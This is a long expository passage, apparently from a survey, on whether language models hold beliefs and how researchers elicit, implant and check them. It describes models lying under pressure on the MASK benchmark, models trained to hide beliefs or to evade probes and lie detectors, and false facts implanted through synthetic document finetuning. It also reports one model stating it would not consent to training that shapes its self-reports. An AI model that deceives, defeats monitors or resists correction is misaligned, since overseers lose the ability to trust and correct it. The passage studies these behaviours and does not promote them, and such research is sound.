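Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that Jamie, a player in a Werewolf game, is a werewolf. It then refuses a bet that wins 2 points if Jamie is one and loses 1 point if not. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the refusal looks incoherent.

To see whether it is, let τ be the value of z at which the model accepts the bet half of the time. Smolin and Wilder's equation then becomes

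odds of accepting = (odds of z / odds of τ)^β

If a model follows the terms of the bet, its τ is one third, which is odds of 0.5. A z of 0.6 is odds of 1.5, three times as high. If β is 2, the odds that the model accepts are 3 squared, or 9 to 1, so it accepts 90% of the time. It still refuses one such bet in ten, so a single refusal shows very little.

Now take a cautious model with a τ of 0.7 and the same β. It accepts only 29% of the time when z is 0.6. A third model might accept 29% of bets whatever it believes. These numbers are invented, but they show what to look for:

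| Model | Accepts at z = 0.3 | Accepts at z = 0.6 | Accepts at z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the terms | 42% | 90% | over 99% |
| Cautious | 3% | 29% | 94% |
| Bets regardless of z | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The last two models refuse the bet on Jamie equally often, so we can distinguish them only by their bets on other players. The cautious model's bets depend on the same z as its stated probabilities, but it accepts only at a higher z. The other model's bets don't depend on z, and this kind of incoherence would count against ascribing the belief to it.

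Smolin and Wilder found the cautious pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher z to say yes when a prompt framed the choice as a bet. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. They don't say whether the effect is irrational, since it could be risk aversion. They conclude that weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, but that these may not work as probabilities. Anyone who took the cautious model's "60%" at face value would still mispredict its bets.

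### Changing a belief to see what else changes

An experimenter can also give a model a new belief and see how far the effects spread. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a persuasive prompt. Mechanistic editing changes the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that seem to store a fact. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model further on generated articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The study used 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

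One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how deeply a model believed this, the researchers first checked whether it used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Then they challenged the claim, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking what it actually believed, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes to test whether the model's activations represented the claim as true.

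Mechanistic editing did not produce beliefs that carried over to other tasks. Prompting and document training both did, but under pressure prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it. Longer reasoning didn't weaken the implanted beliefs much either. Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

Standard truth probes didn't distinguish between the two methods. After either one, they mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, even though the prompted model would soon drop the claim. A probe reading taken in a conversation where nobody challenges the claim is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief.

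Document training worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes identified, because the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected traces of those words.

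Training can also make a model treat new claims in its prompt more like things it already knows. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a tag before its document. They then used the tag to give the model facts it had never seen. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on it without citing the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. But the model gave way to a user's objections more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did.

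Sutradhar and Roger raised the rate further by rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. They acknowledge that this makes the score harder to trust, because the training targets almost exactly what the score measures. As a check, they translated the model's activations into words while it answered. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false claim, but rarely when the trained model did.

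Some implanted beliefs don't have the wider effects their designers want. Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored, can become broadly malicious. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers and compatible with good behaviour, but this did not protect the model from that wider change. Slocum and colleagues had tested only isolated facts and warned that beliefs about values might be different.

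Smith and colleagues add that researchers have to check an implanted belief as they would any other, because the same doubts about role-play and context apply.

### The network, the conversation or the character

In all of these experiments, researchers ascribe beliefs to "the model," but the same trained network can run thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a belief depends on the conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then restarted the model five times from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability each time. Suppose the answers about Jamie cluster around 40% after one piece of reasoning and around 70% after another. The network and the case are the same, so the difference comes from the reasoning. Across 30 cases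 per domain, such differences typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case.

They also inferred z from the answers that followed one piece of reasoning and used it to predict the answers that followed another. These predictions were usually clearly better than chance, so conversations with the same network tend to share beliefs. Predictions within a single conversation were generally better, sometimes much better. People also reach different conclusions when they think a problem through twice, and we don't say they are two believers. But the network can hold both views of Jamie at the same time, in conversations that have no contact with each other.

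Several philosophers have concluded that the believer is something like the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says the systems people talk to have quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as expressing that belief, whether or not the belief is real. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out Chalmers's reasons for not assigning quasi-beliefs to the network. The network is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts. The hardware isn't a good candidate either, because one conversation may move between computers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many conversations.

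Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). They look for something whose behavior can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires. They find the network as a whole too inconsistent, but behavior within a single conversation can be predicted this way if the observer ascribes a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals in the prompt.

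A service may also switch to a different network in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers counts the whole thread as one entity, because each network takes over the conversation from the last. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a switch brings in a new mind. In their example, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", and a state representing "rabbit" became active before it began the line. If another network took over after Claude had written the opening words, "His hunger", it would read those words but wouldn't inherit the state, and might end the line differently.

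Beckmann and Butlin seem to be right about beliefs. A new network that takes over a thread has whatever beliefs its own training produced, so the thread could begin with the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia and continue with the belief that Sydney is, even though no one gave a reason to change.

They also consider whether the believer could be a character. Chalmers uses the name Aura for a kind of character that many people have written to him about, which emerges over long conversations and says it is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation and edited the network's stored activations from its earlier replies, moving them towards those of the usual Assistant. When they asked the network who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, and the edited version called itself a "language model" every time. The experiment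 is small, but it suggests that a character can have an internal basis that lasts from one reply to the next.

On one version of this view, the believer is the character within a single conversation, so a conversation that drifts from the Assistant to Aura contains two believers in turn. Treating them as separate would help with prediction, because Aura doesn't behave like an assistant that wants to be helpful and is following the user's instructions. But Aura would begin with full access to everything the Assistant had represented, as if a person were born with someone else's memories. On the other version, Aura is the same believer in every conversation with that network. If two users then told Aura contradictory things, it could believe both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

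Whether characters have beliefs of their own also depends on how deeply the character affects the network. Beckmann and Butlin cite Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the pattern in a network's activations that marks claims as true or false can change with the character. The historical figures in the experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues barely affected such patterns. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish personas, stable sets of traits that the network tends to settle into, from shallow roles that it plays on top of them.

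The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He argues that the lasting character is an illusion, because little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step also draws on a large store of activations from earlier steps, which can include states like the one for "rabbit". *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the characters differently, by comparing them to characters in Dungeons & Dragons, which the players sustain by keeping track of one another's minds. It argues that such characters can count as having minds of their own.

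Different beliefs may belong to different things. Almost every conversation with a network may share the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so it makes sense to ascribe that belief to the network. A view about Jamie depends on one stretch of reasoning, so it belongs more naturally to the conversation containing that reasoning. If anything believes that it is conscious, Aura is a better candidate than the Assistant running on the same weights.

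### What successful prediction leaves open

A hospital's risk calculator could also do very well on Smolin and Wilder's test. If it computed each patient's risk and compared it with the threshold in the prompt, one number per patient would predict all its decisions, but few people would say it believes anything. Interpretationists can accept that the calculator has beliefs or, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, add further conditions for belief, partly to exclude devices such as thermometers. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, wants an account that also covers conscious experience, and better predictions wouldn't provide one.

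The test also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, whereas a model working as an agent for hours has to update its beliefs as it acts.

The test also doesn't show that a model could report the belief as its own. All 16 prompts ask about a patient, a player or an experiment, not about what the model believes, so "60%" is an answer about Jamie. For the best models, that answer is a good guide to z, but observers calculate z, and the network need not represent it as the model's own opinion. The cautious model could state its 60% accurately without representing the fact that it turns down most bets at that level.

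The branching experiment adds a practical difficulty. If someone opens a new conversation and asks the model what it believed about Jamie in the last one, the model has no access to the reasoning behind its earlier view. It can only think about Jamie again and may come to a different view.

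## How are belief reports elicited and checked?

Researchers usually start by asking a model what it believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued that a model asked about its beliefs probably doesn't find the relevant internal state and put it into words, because it only needs an answer that is reasonable by the standards of its training. The format of the question, the situation and the model's training can all change that answer, so researchers compare it with what the model says elsewhere, what it does and what its activations contain.

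### Ways of asking

A researcher can ask whether Canberra is the capital of Australia in at least seven ways.

| Format | What the researcher does | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Asks an open question and reads the reply | What the model will assert | Someone has to interpret replies such as "many people say Canberra" |
| Yes or no | Allows only two answers | Which answer the model favours | A model with no view still has to pick one |
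| Rating scale | Asks how sure the model is, from 0 to 9 | The number the model gives after reading the question | The question may change the state |
| Stated probability | Asks for a percentage | The model's estimate, put into words | "90%" may be a habit of phrasing |
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token | How far the model leans towards each word | They depend on the wording as well as the claim |
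| Repeated sampling | Asks many times and counts the answers | How stable the answer is | A lie can be as stable as a belief |
| Choice with stakes | Offers a bet or asks for a decision | Whether the claim guides a choice | Caution also affects the choice |

Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but *Don't Ask* cites a finding that models' survey answers depend on the order and labels of the options. Researchers can check for this by swapping the options. If a model picks option A whether A is Canberra or Sydney, its answer depends on the letter rather than the city.

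Token probabilities give more information than a single answer, since they distinguish a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 from one that gives it 0.99. But they cover only the next token. If the model reasons first, its reasoning may determine the answer before that token, and "Yes" then gets a probability close to 1 even though a second attempt might have ended in "No". Sampling repeatedly from the start shows that variation, which was large in the experiment about Jamie the suspected werewolf. Repeated sampling can still miss information that the model has, as Gekhman and colleagues showed with their probe.

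Bets and decisions test whether the claim affects what the model does, and for the best models, a stated probability predicts them well.

### What a rating measures

In *Don't Ask*, Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi tested numeric ratings on eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. The models rated moods rather than beliefs, namely how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. Martorell and Bianchi use these words for patterns in the activations and take no position on whether models feel anything. Their design would work for any state a researcher wants to measure with a number.

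To build a probe for happiness, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions while acting happy and then while acting sad, and took the difference between the average activations. They built the other three probes the same way. Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, then deleted the question and answer so that neither could affect the rest of the conversation. They calculated the rating from the token probabilities of the ten digits. For example, a model that gives "6" and "8" a probability of 0.5 each gets a rating of 7.

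They read each probe over the reply before the question and again just before the model answered. Where a rating and its probe were clearly related, the earlier reading explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the later one 13.6%. The question typically moved the readings about three standard deviations from where they stood after the user's real next message, and a question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. Asking any question therefore changed the model's state, and the ratings followed the changed state more closely than the original one.

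When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and mood, so the ratings depend at least partly on the model's activations. But a rating was most closely related to the probe for its own mood in only 9 of the 32, so the ratings weren't specific to the mood in question. A model's rating of its own mood was also related to its rating of the user's mood almost as closely as to its rating of "the assistant", which is presumably itself. Larger models did no better at matching the state before the question or at picking out the right mood.

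Martorell and Bianchi list several limitations. They used one wording per mood and didn't let the models reason before answering. The later probe reading may also partly reflect the number the model is about to give, which would exaggerate the match. A belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is presumably harder to disturb than a mood, so the results matter more for questions such as "How sure were you when you wrote that?", where the state in question may have changed by the time the model answers.

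### Separating a belief from a lie

A model may also say something it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy, which depends on whether the belief is true.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples is about a claim with a known answer, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test has three steps:

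1. The model gets a pressure prompt, a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. The prompt might have it write publicity for a zoo that advertises mammoths. Its answer is the statement, S.
2. In a neutral setting, the researchers ask the model the direct question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. If the answers fit together, they give the belief, B. If not, the model counts as having no belief about the claim.
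3. Another model works out which answer each reply amounts to, and a program compares S with B.

A model has lied if it says in the neutral setting that the zoo has no mammoths but says under pressure that the zoo has some. If it says in both settings that the zoo has mammoths, it is honest but inaccurate. A model that believes the zoo has mammoths but denies it under pressure counts as lying, even though its statement is true.

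Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that present new evidence, since those might change the model's belief instead of making it lie. They also excluded obvious fiction and questions of opinion. The benchmark counts only false statements as lies, so it doesn't count misleading omissions.

None of the 30 models tested in early 2025 was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (correlation −0.60). These rates don't show how often models lie in ordinary use, because contributors wrote the prompts to make models lie and tried them out on seven models as they wrote.

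To check the benchmark, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier answers, this time without the pressure to lie, for instance by releasing the model from its role. Its admissions and denials agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the benchmark identifies statements the model will later admit were lies, but weaker evidence that the model knew it was lying at the time, since it could reread its answer and compare it with what it knows.

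The benchmark doesn't measure intent. Ren and colleagues built the intent into the scenarios, so a model that is only following an instruction to play a part gets the same verdict as one that is trying to fool someone. The neutral setting is also a problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its answer on anything in a prompt or missing from it, so no prompt can show what the model "really" thinks independent of context. B is the model's answer in a context without an obvious reason to lie. That is a sensible stand-in for a belief about mammoths, but a poor one for any claim on which the model's answer changes with each harmless rewording.

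### MASK scores in 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 private examples, and a model's score is the share on which it doesn't lie. By October 2026 the top score was 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on scored 95.33%. However, evasive answers and missing beliefs count as not lying, and these make up about 25 to 35% of responses. A score of 96% could therefore mean 66% honest answers, 30% evasions and 4% lies. In 27% of the examples, the system prompt supplies the relevant fact and nobody asks the model what it believes, so the scoring relies on the assumption that the model believes its system prompt.

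Newer models aren't always more honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had an honesty rate of 95.4%, equal to that of the best earlier Claude models. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It complies more often when a system prompt tells it to state something it knows is untrue but considers fairly harmless.

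Grading also makes a large difference. xAI's safety framework once set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. xAI replied that the model was meant for coding and that the result was not a serious concern. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying.

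Both the models and the grading changed, so it is hard to say how much of that fall reflects greater honesty. The new rule is reasonable in principle, because an actor isn't lying when performing a script. But it applies only when the model is aware that it is playing a role, so graders also have to judge what the model believes it is doing.

### What shifts a self-report

Psychologists check a questionnaire by seeing whether people's answers predict their behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 11 leading models, using four tasks that included tests of honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

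One study compared two kinds of questionnaire. The Big Five measures broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behavior measure a person's intention to do one particular thing, so one on sycophancy might include a question about whether the model intends to correct a user who is wrong. When a model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, its stated intentions predicted its behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. Its Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. This difference is partly expected, because broad traits predict specific actions only weakly in people too.

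When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, most models' self-descriptions no longer matched their behaviour, especially on sycophancy. The match persisted best for implicit bias and partly for honesty. Giving the models a persona made their self-descriptions richer and more stable, but their behaviour still didn't match them.

When a model reports on its behaviour and is tested in the same conversation, it can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. Kocielnik and colleagues think this explains some of the agreement between reports and behaviour. A model that says it will correct users and then does so may be following its own answer as it would an instruction, without having had that tendency before the question. So researchers checking a belief report should test behaviour in a new conversation. They should also ask about the specific claim or action,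 because a general description such as "I am honest" predicts little.

*Don't Ask* cites findings that models give more socially desirable answers when they can infer that someone is assessing them, and that their answers to a welfare questionnaire change when researchers reword it without changing its meaning.

### When training supplies the answer

Developers can also train a model to give a particular answer about itself. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. In each conversation, the model named a creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, wrote the piece, and then described its thinking during the task and rated that thinking on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional".

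Across 4,595 conversations, models denied having preferences 11.4% of the time in the first stage, and 18.0% of the final surveys contained a denial. When a model denied having preferences in the first stage, its survey also contained a denial 52 to 63% of the time, compared with 10 to 16% otherwise. Rates varied widely between models. Of the 115 models, 84 made denials in at most a quarter of conversations at each stage, while the Qwen 3.5 models did so in 82 to 95% at both. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences only 5% of the time in the first stage, but 85% of its surveys contained denials.

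DeTure concludes that developers train models to deny their inner states and that this should make us distrust the models' other self-reports. DeTure compares this to finding out that someone drilled an employee to deny having opinions about the job, which would make you trust the employee less on everything. But DeTure's evidence is what finished models say, which doesn't show which part of their training produced those statements. The models' answers also vary widely, which is evidence against the industry having a single policy.

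We also don't know that the denials are false. DeTure treats the choice of a writing prompt as proof of a preference, but a model without preferences could still name a prompt when asked. The survey may also have discouraged denials, since its introduction cited research on introspection in models.

If training has fixed a model's answer about whether it has some state, the model will give that answer whether or not it has the state. The answer is then ungrounded, even if it happens to be right. This applies equally to a model trained to say that it has feelings or that it is content.

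Anthropic's models show how hard this problem is to avoid. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude, which explains how Claude should act and why. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour aligns with its values. Honesty is one of those values, so an observer would expect Claude to say that it cares about honesty whether training had changed its conduct or only how it describes itself.

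In interviews about its welfare, Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern was whether its self-reports were valid. It often noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and it consistently said that it wouldn't consent to training that shapes those reports. Training could have produced this concern too, but the argument is still a good one, even when a model makes it.

### Reading truth from activations

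Probes offer a check that doesn't depend on the model's own reports. To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at its last word, because only those can reflect the whole statement. They usually choose a late layer, assuming that the model must represent what a sentence means before it can represent whether it is true. The probe receives only these activations, not the sentence itself, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe until its scores match the statements' true or false labels.

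A good probe should also work on subjects it wasn't trained on. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for the model LLaMA 30B, added a set of statements about capital cities, and got accuracies of 69 to 97%.

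These were the probes that failed on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, their accuracy dropped from about 82% to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18%, because it would be wrong on every sentence it had classified correctly without the negation. These probes seem to have done something between ignoring "not" and handling it correctly, reacting partly to the familiar combination of "the earth" and "orbit the sun".

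Levinstein and Herrmann also trained the probes on the original versions of the test sentences and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. They accept that more varied examples would probably produce better probes, but doubt that this would solve the underlying problem, because a probe can learn any property that happens to correlate with truth in its training set.

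The labels also make it harder to find beliefs, because they record what is true rather than what the model believes. If the model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training still pushes the probe to score "Canberra is the capital" as true.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training then makes the following quantity as small as possible across many such pairs:

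loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. With 0.5 for both it is 0.25, and with 0.9 for both it is 1.45. The loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ trade places, so the method can sort answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is true.

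Properties other than truth also switch between the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. The most obvious is the word itself, which the method removes by subtracting the typical difference between the two versions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. For example, if every question mentions a user's opinion, the probe could learn whether the answer agrees with the user. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, failed to generalise in basic ways.

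### Newer probes and lie detectors

A probe with only two classes must label every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions behind existing probes and propose a probe with more than two classes.

To test a lie detector, researchers need cases where they know the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hide a belief, then checked that the belief appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. According to a summary of the work, most earlier deceptive models don't meet this standard. For comparison, Cooney also used prompts to make 31 open-weight models lie.

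The four detectors were two activation probes, a classifier that uses output probabilities, and another model that reads the reasoning. On prompted lies, all four worked better on more capable models. On lies that came from training, the probes and the output classifier got much worse, but the model that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared). That figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney's checks favoured models whose hidden beliefs were readable in their reasoning. This kind of detector may also become less useful, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

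Even 0.82 is too low for most monitoring. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 1,000 answers, and a detector is right 82% of the time on both lies and honest answers. The detector would catch about 16 of the lies but also flag about 176 honest answers, so only about one in twelve flagged answers would be a lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

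Some deception doesn't involve a false statement. Someone selling a car that has been in a crash might answer a question about accidents with "It passed its inspection last month". *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably mislead in this way. A truth probe detects statements that the model represents as false, so even a perfect one would not flag the seller's answer.

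Training can also defeat a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and a model that the researchers trained to evade the method. They recommend using it alongside other checks in an audit.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose researchers have a model's report of which city is the capital of Australia, a probe reading, and the model's behaviour when planning a weekend in the capital. Each points to either Canberra or Sydney. Either all three agree or one differs from the other two, which gives four cases.

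| Report | Probe | Behaviour | What this supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Plans a visit to Canberra | The model believes that Canberra is the capital | Does the belief survive a challenge? |
| Sydney | Canberra | Plans a visit to Canberra | The model believes it is Canberra but says otherwise, as a lie or as part of a role | What does it say in a neutral setting? |
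| Canberra | Canberra | Plans a visit to the Sydney Harbour Bridge | The model has the information but doesn't use it here | Does it use it in other tasks? |
| Canberra | Sydney | Plans a visit to Canberra | The probe is probably wrong | Does the probe work on similar sentences, including negated ones? |

Agreement is the best evidence of a belief, but it can be short-lived. Slocum and colleagues gave a model false beliefs through its prompt. These beliefs passed all three checks, but the model often dropped them when they were argued against. Agreement also doesn't show that the report is grounded, because the report and the travel plan could have separate causes.

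Sturgeon and colleagues trained role-playing models that partly fit the second row, since the models defended claims that the probes scored as false. The maze experiment resembles the third row, since a model correctly reported a wall and then chose to walk into it.

The fourth row could also mean that the model secretly believes the capital is Sydney while speaking and acting as if it were Canberra. But a weekend trip gives the model no reason to hide its belief, and probes fail often enough to explain the mismatch. A hidden belief would be harder to dismiss if the model had something to gain by hiding it and the probe had already proved reliable on the same kind of claim.

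## Can a model tell which of its beliefs are likely to be right?

In one of McCarthy's examples, a program that plans trips has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and to the airline's reservation computer. It also has to recognise that it lacks this knowledge itself, or it would have no reason to ask. McCarthy thought programs would need beliefs about beliefs for this kind of reasoning.

A chatbot with a search tool can answer from memory, look the answer up or admit that it doesn't know. The simplest way to choose is by confidence. For example, a developer might have the model search whenever it is less than 80% sure, but this only helps if the model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

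### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that researchers often confuse the two.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. The constant model reports 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. The sorting model reports 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right, and reports 40% on the other 40 and gets 16 right. It is also perfectly calibrated. The overconfident model sorts the questions the same way but reports 99% and 80% instead.

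The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

constant model: (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21

sorting model: (54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 16 × 0.6² + 24 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.15

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

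| Model | What it says | Average calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Sorting | 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 99% or 80% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

The overconfident model has the worst Brier score, but it is more useful than the constant model. A developer who knows its record can read "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 40%. With that correction, it does as well as the sorting model. No such correction can help the constant model, because it gives every answer the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside calibration error because a constant answer can bring the error to zero.

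AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks, so Fleming and Lau prefer a measure that corrects for this. It is the amount of evidence an ideal rater would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, divided by the amount of evidence reflected in the answers. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers was lost in judging them. Researchers have begun to apply this ratio to language models, and a survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), cites early evidence that it varies with the subject of the questions.

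### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used two methods to measure the confidence of models with up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is given a question with its own answer and has to label that answer true or false. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and on short-answer questions it improved further when the prompt also included five of the model's own attempts.

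P(IK) is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers collected 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question, so if 20 were right, the correct P(IK) was two thirds. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this share from the question alone. Its predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, the predictions were also good for arithmetic questions (0.928) but poor for missing words in stories (0.606).

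P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model gave an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%.

Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is about the world, because whether Canberra is Australia's capital doesn't depend on who gave the answer. P(IK) is about the model, since different models know different things. But the researchers concede that a model might do well at P(IK) by learning which questions are generally hard.

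To check, they trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. General difficulty can't explain this, because it would push both models' estimates in the same direction. The gaps are small, though, at 5 to 7 percentage points.

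Most of these tests used models without post-training. A version trained to be a helpful chatbot looked badly miscalibrated, but rescaling its probabilities with a single temperature setting largely fixed this. Like the overconfident model in the table, it gave poorly calibrated probabilities that still carried useful information.

### How well current models do

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and always saying "25%" gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini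 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as knowing which answers to doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving 82.7% as its confidence every time. Varying its confidence cut that by 28%. The volunteer got 70.5% right, which would have meant a score of 0.208 with constant confidence, and cut that by half. This is only one person, but they seem to have been better than the model at knowing which answers to doubt.

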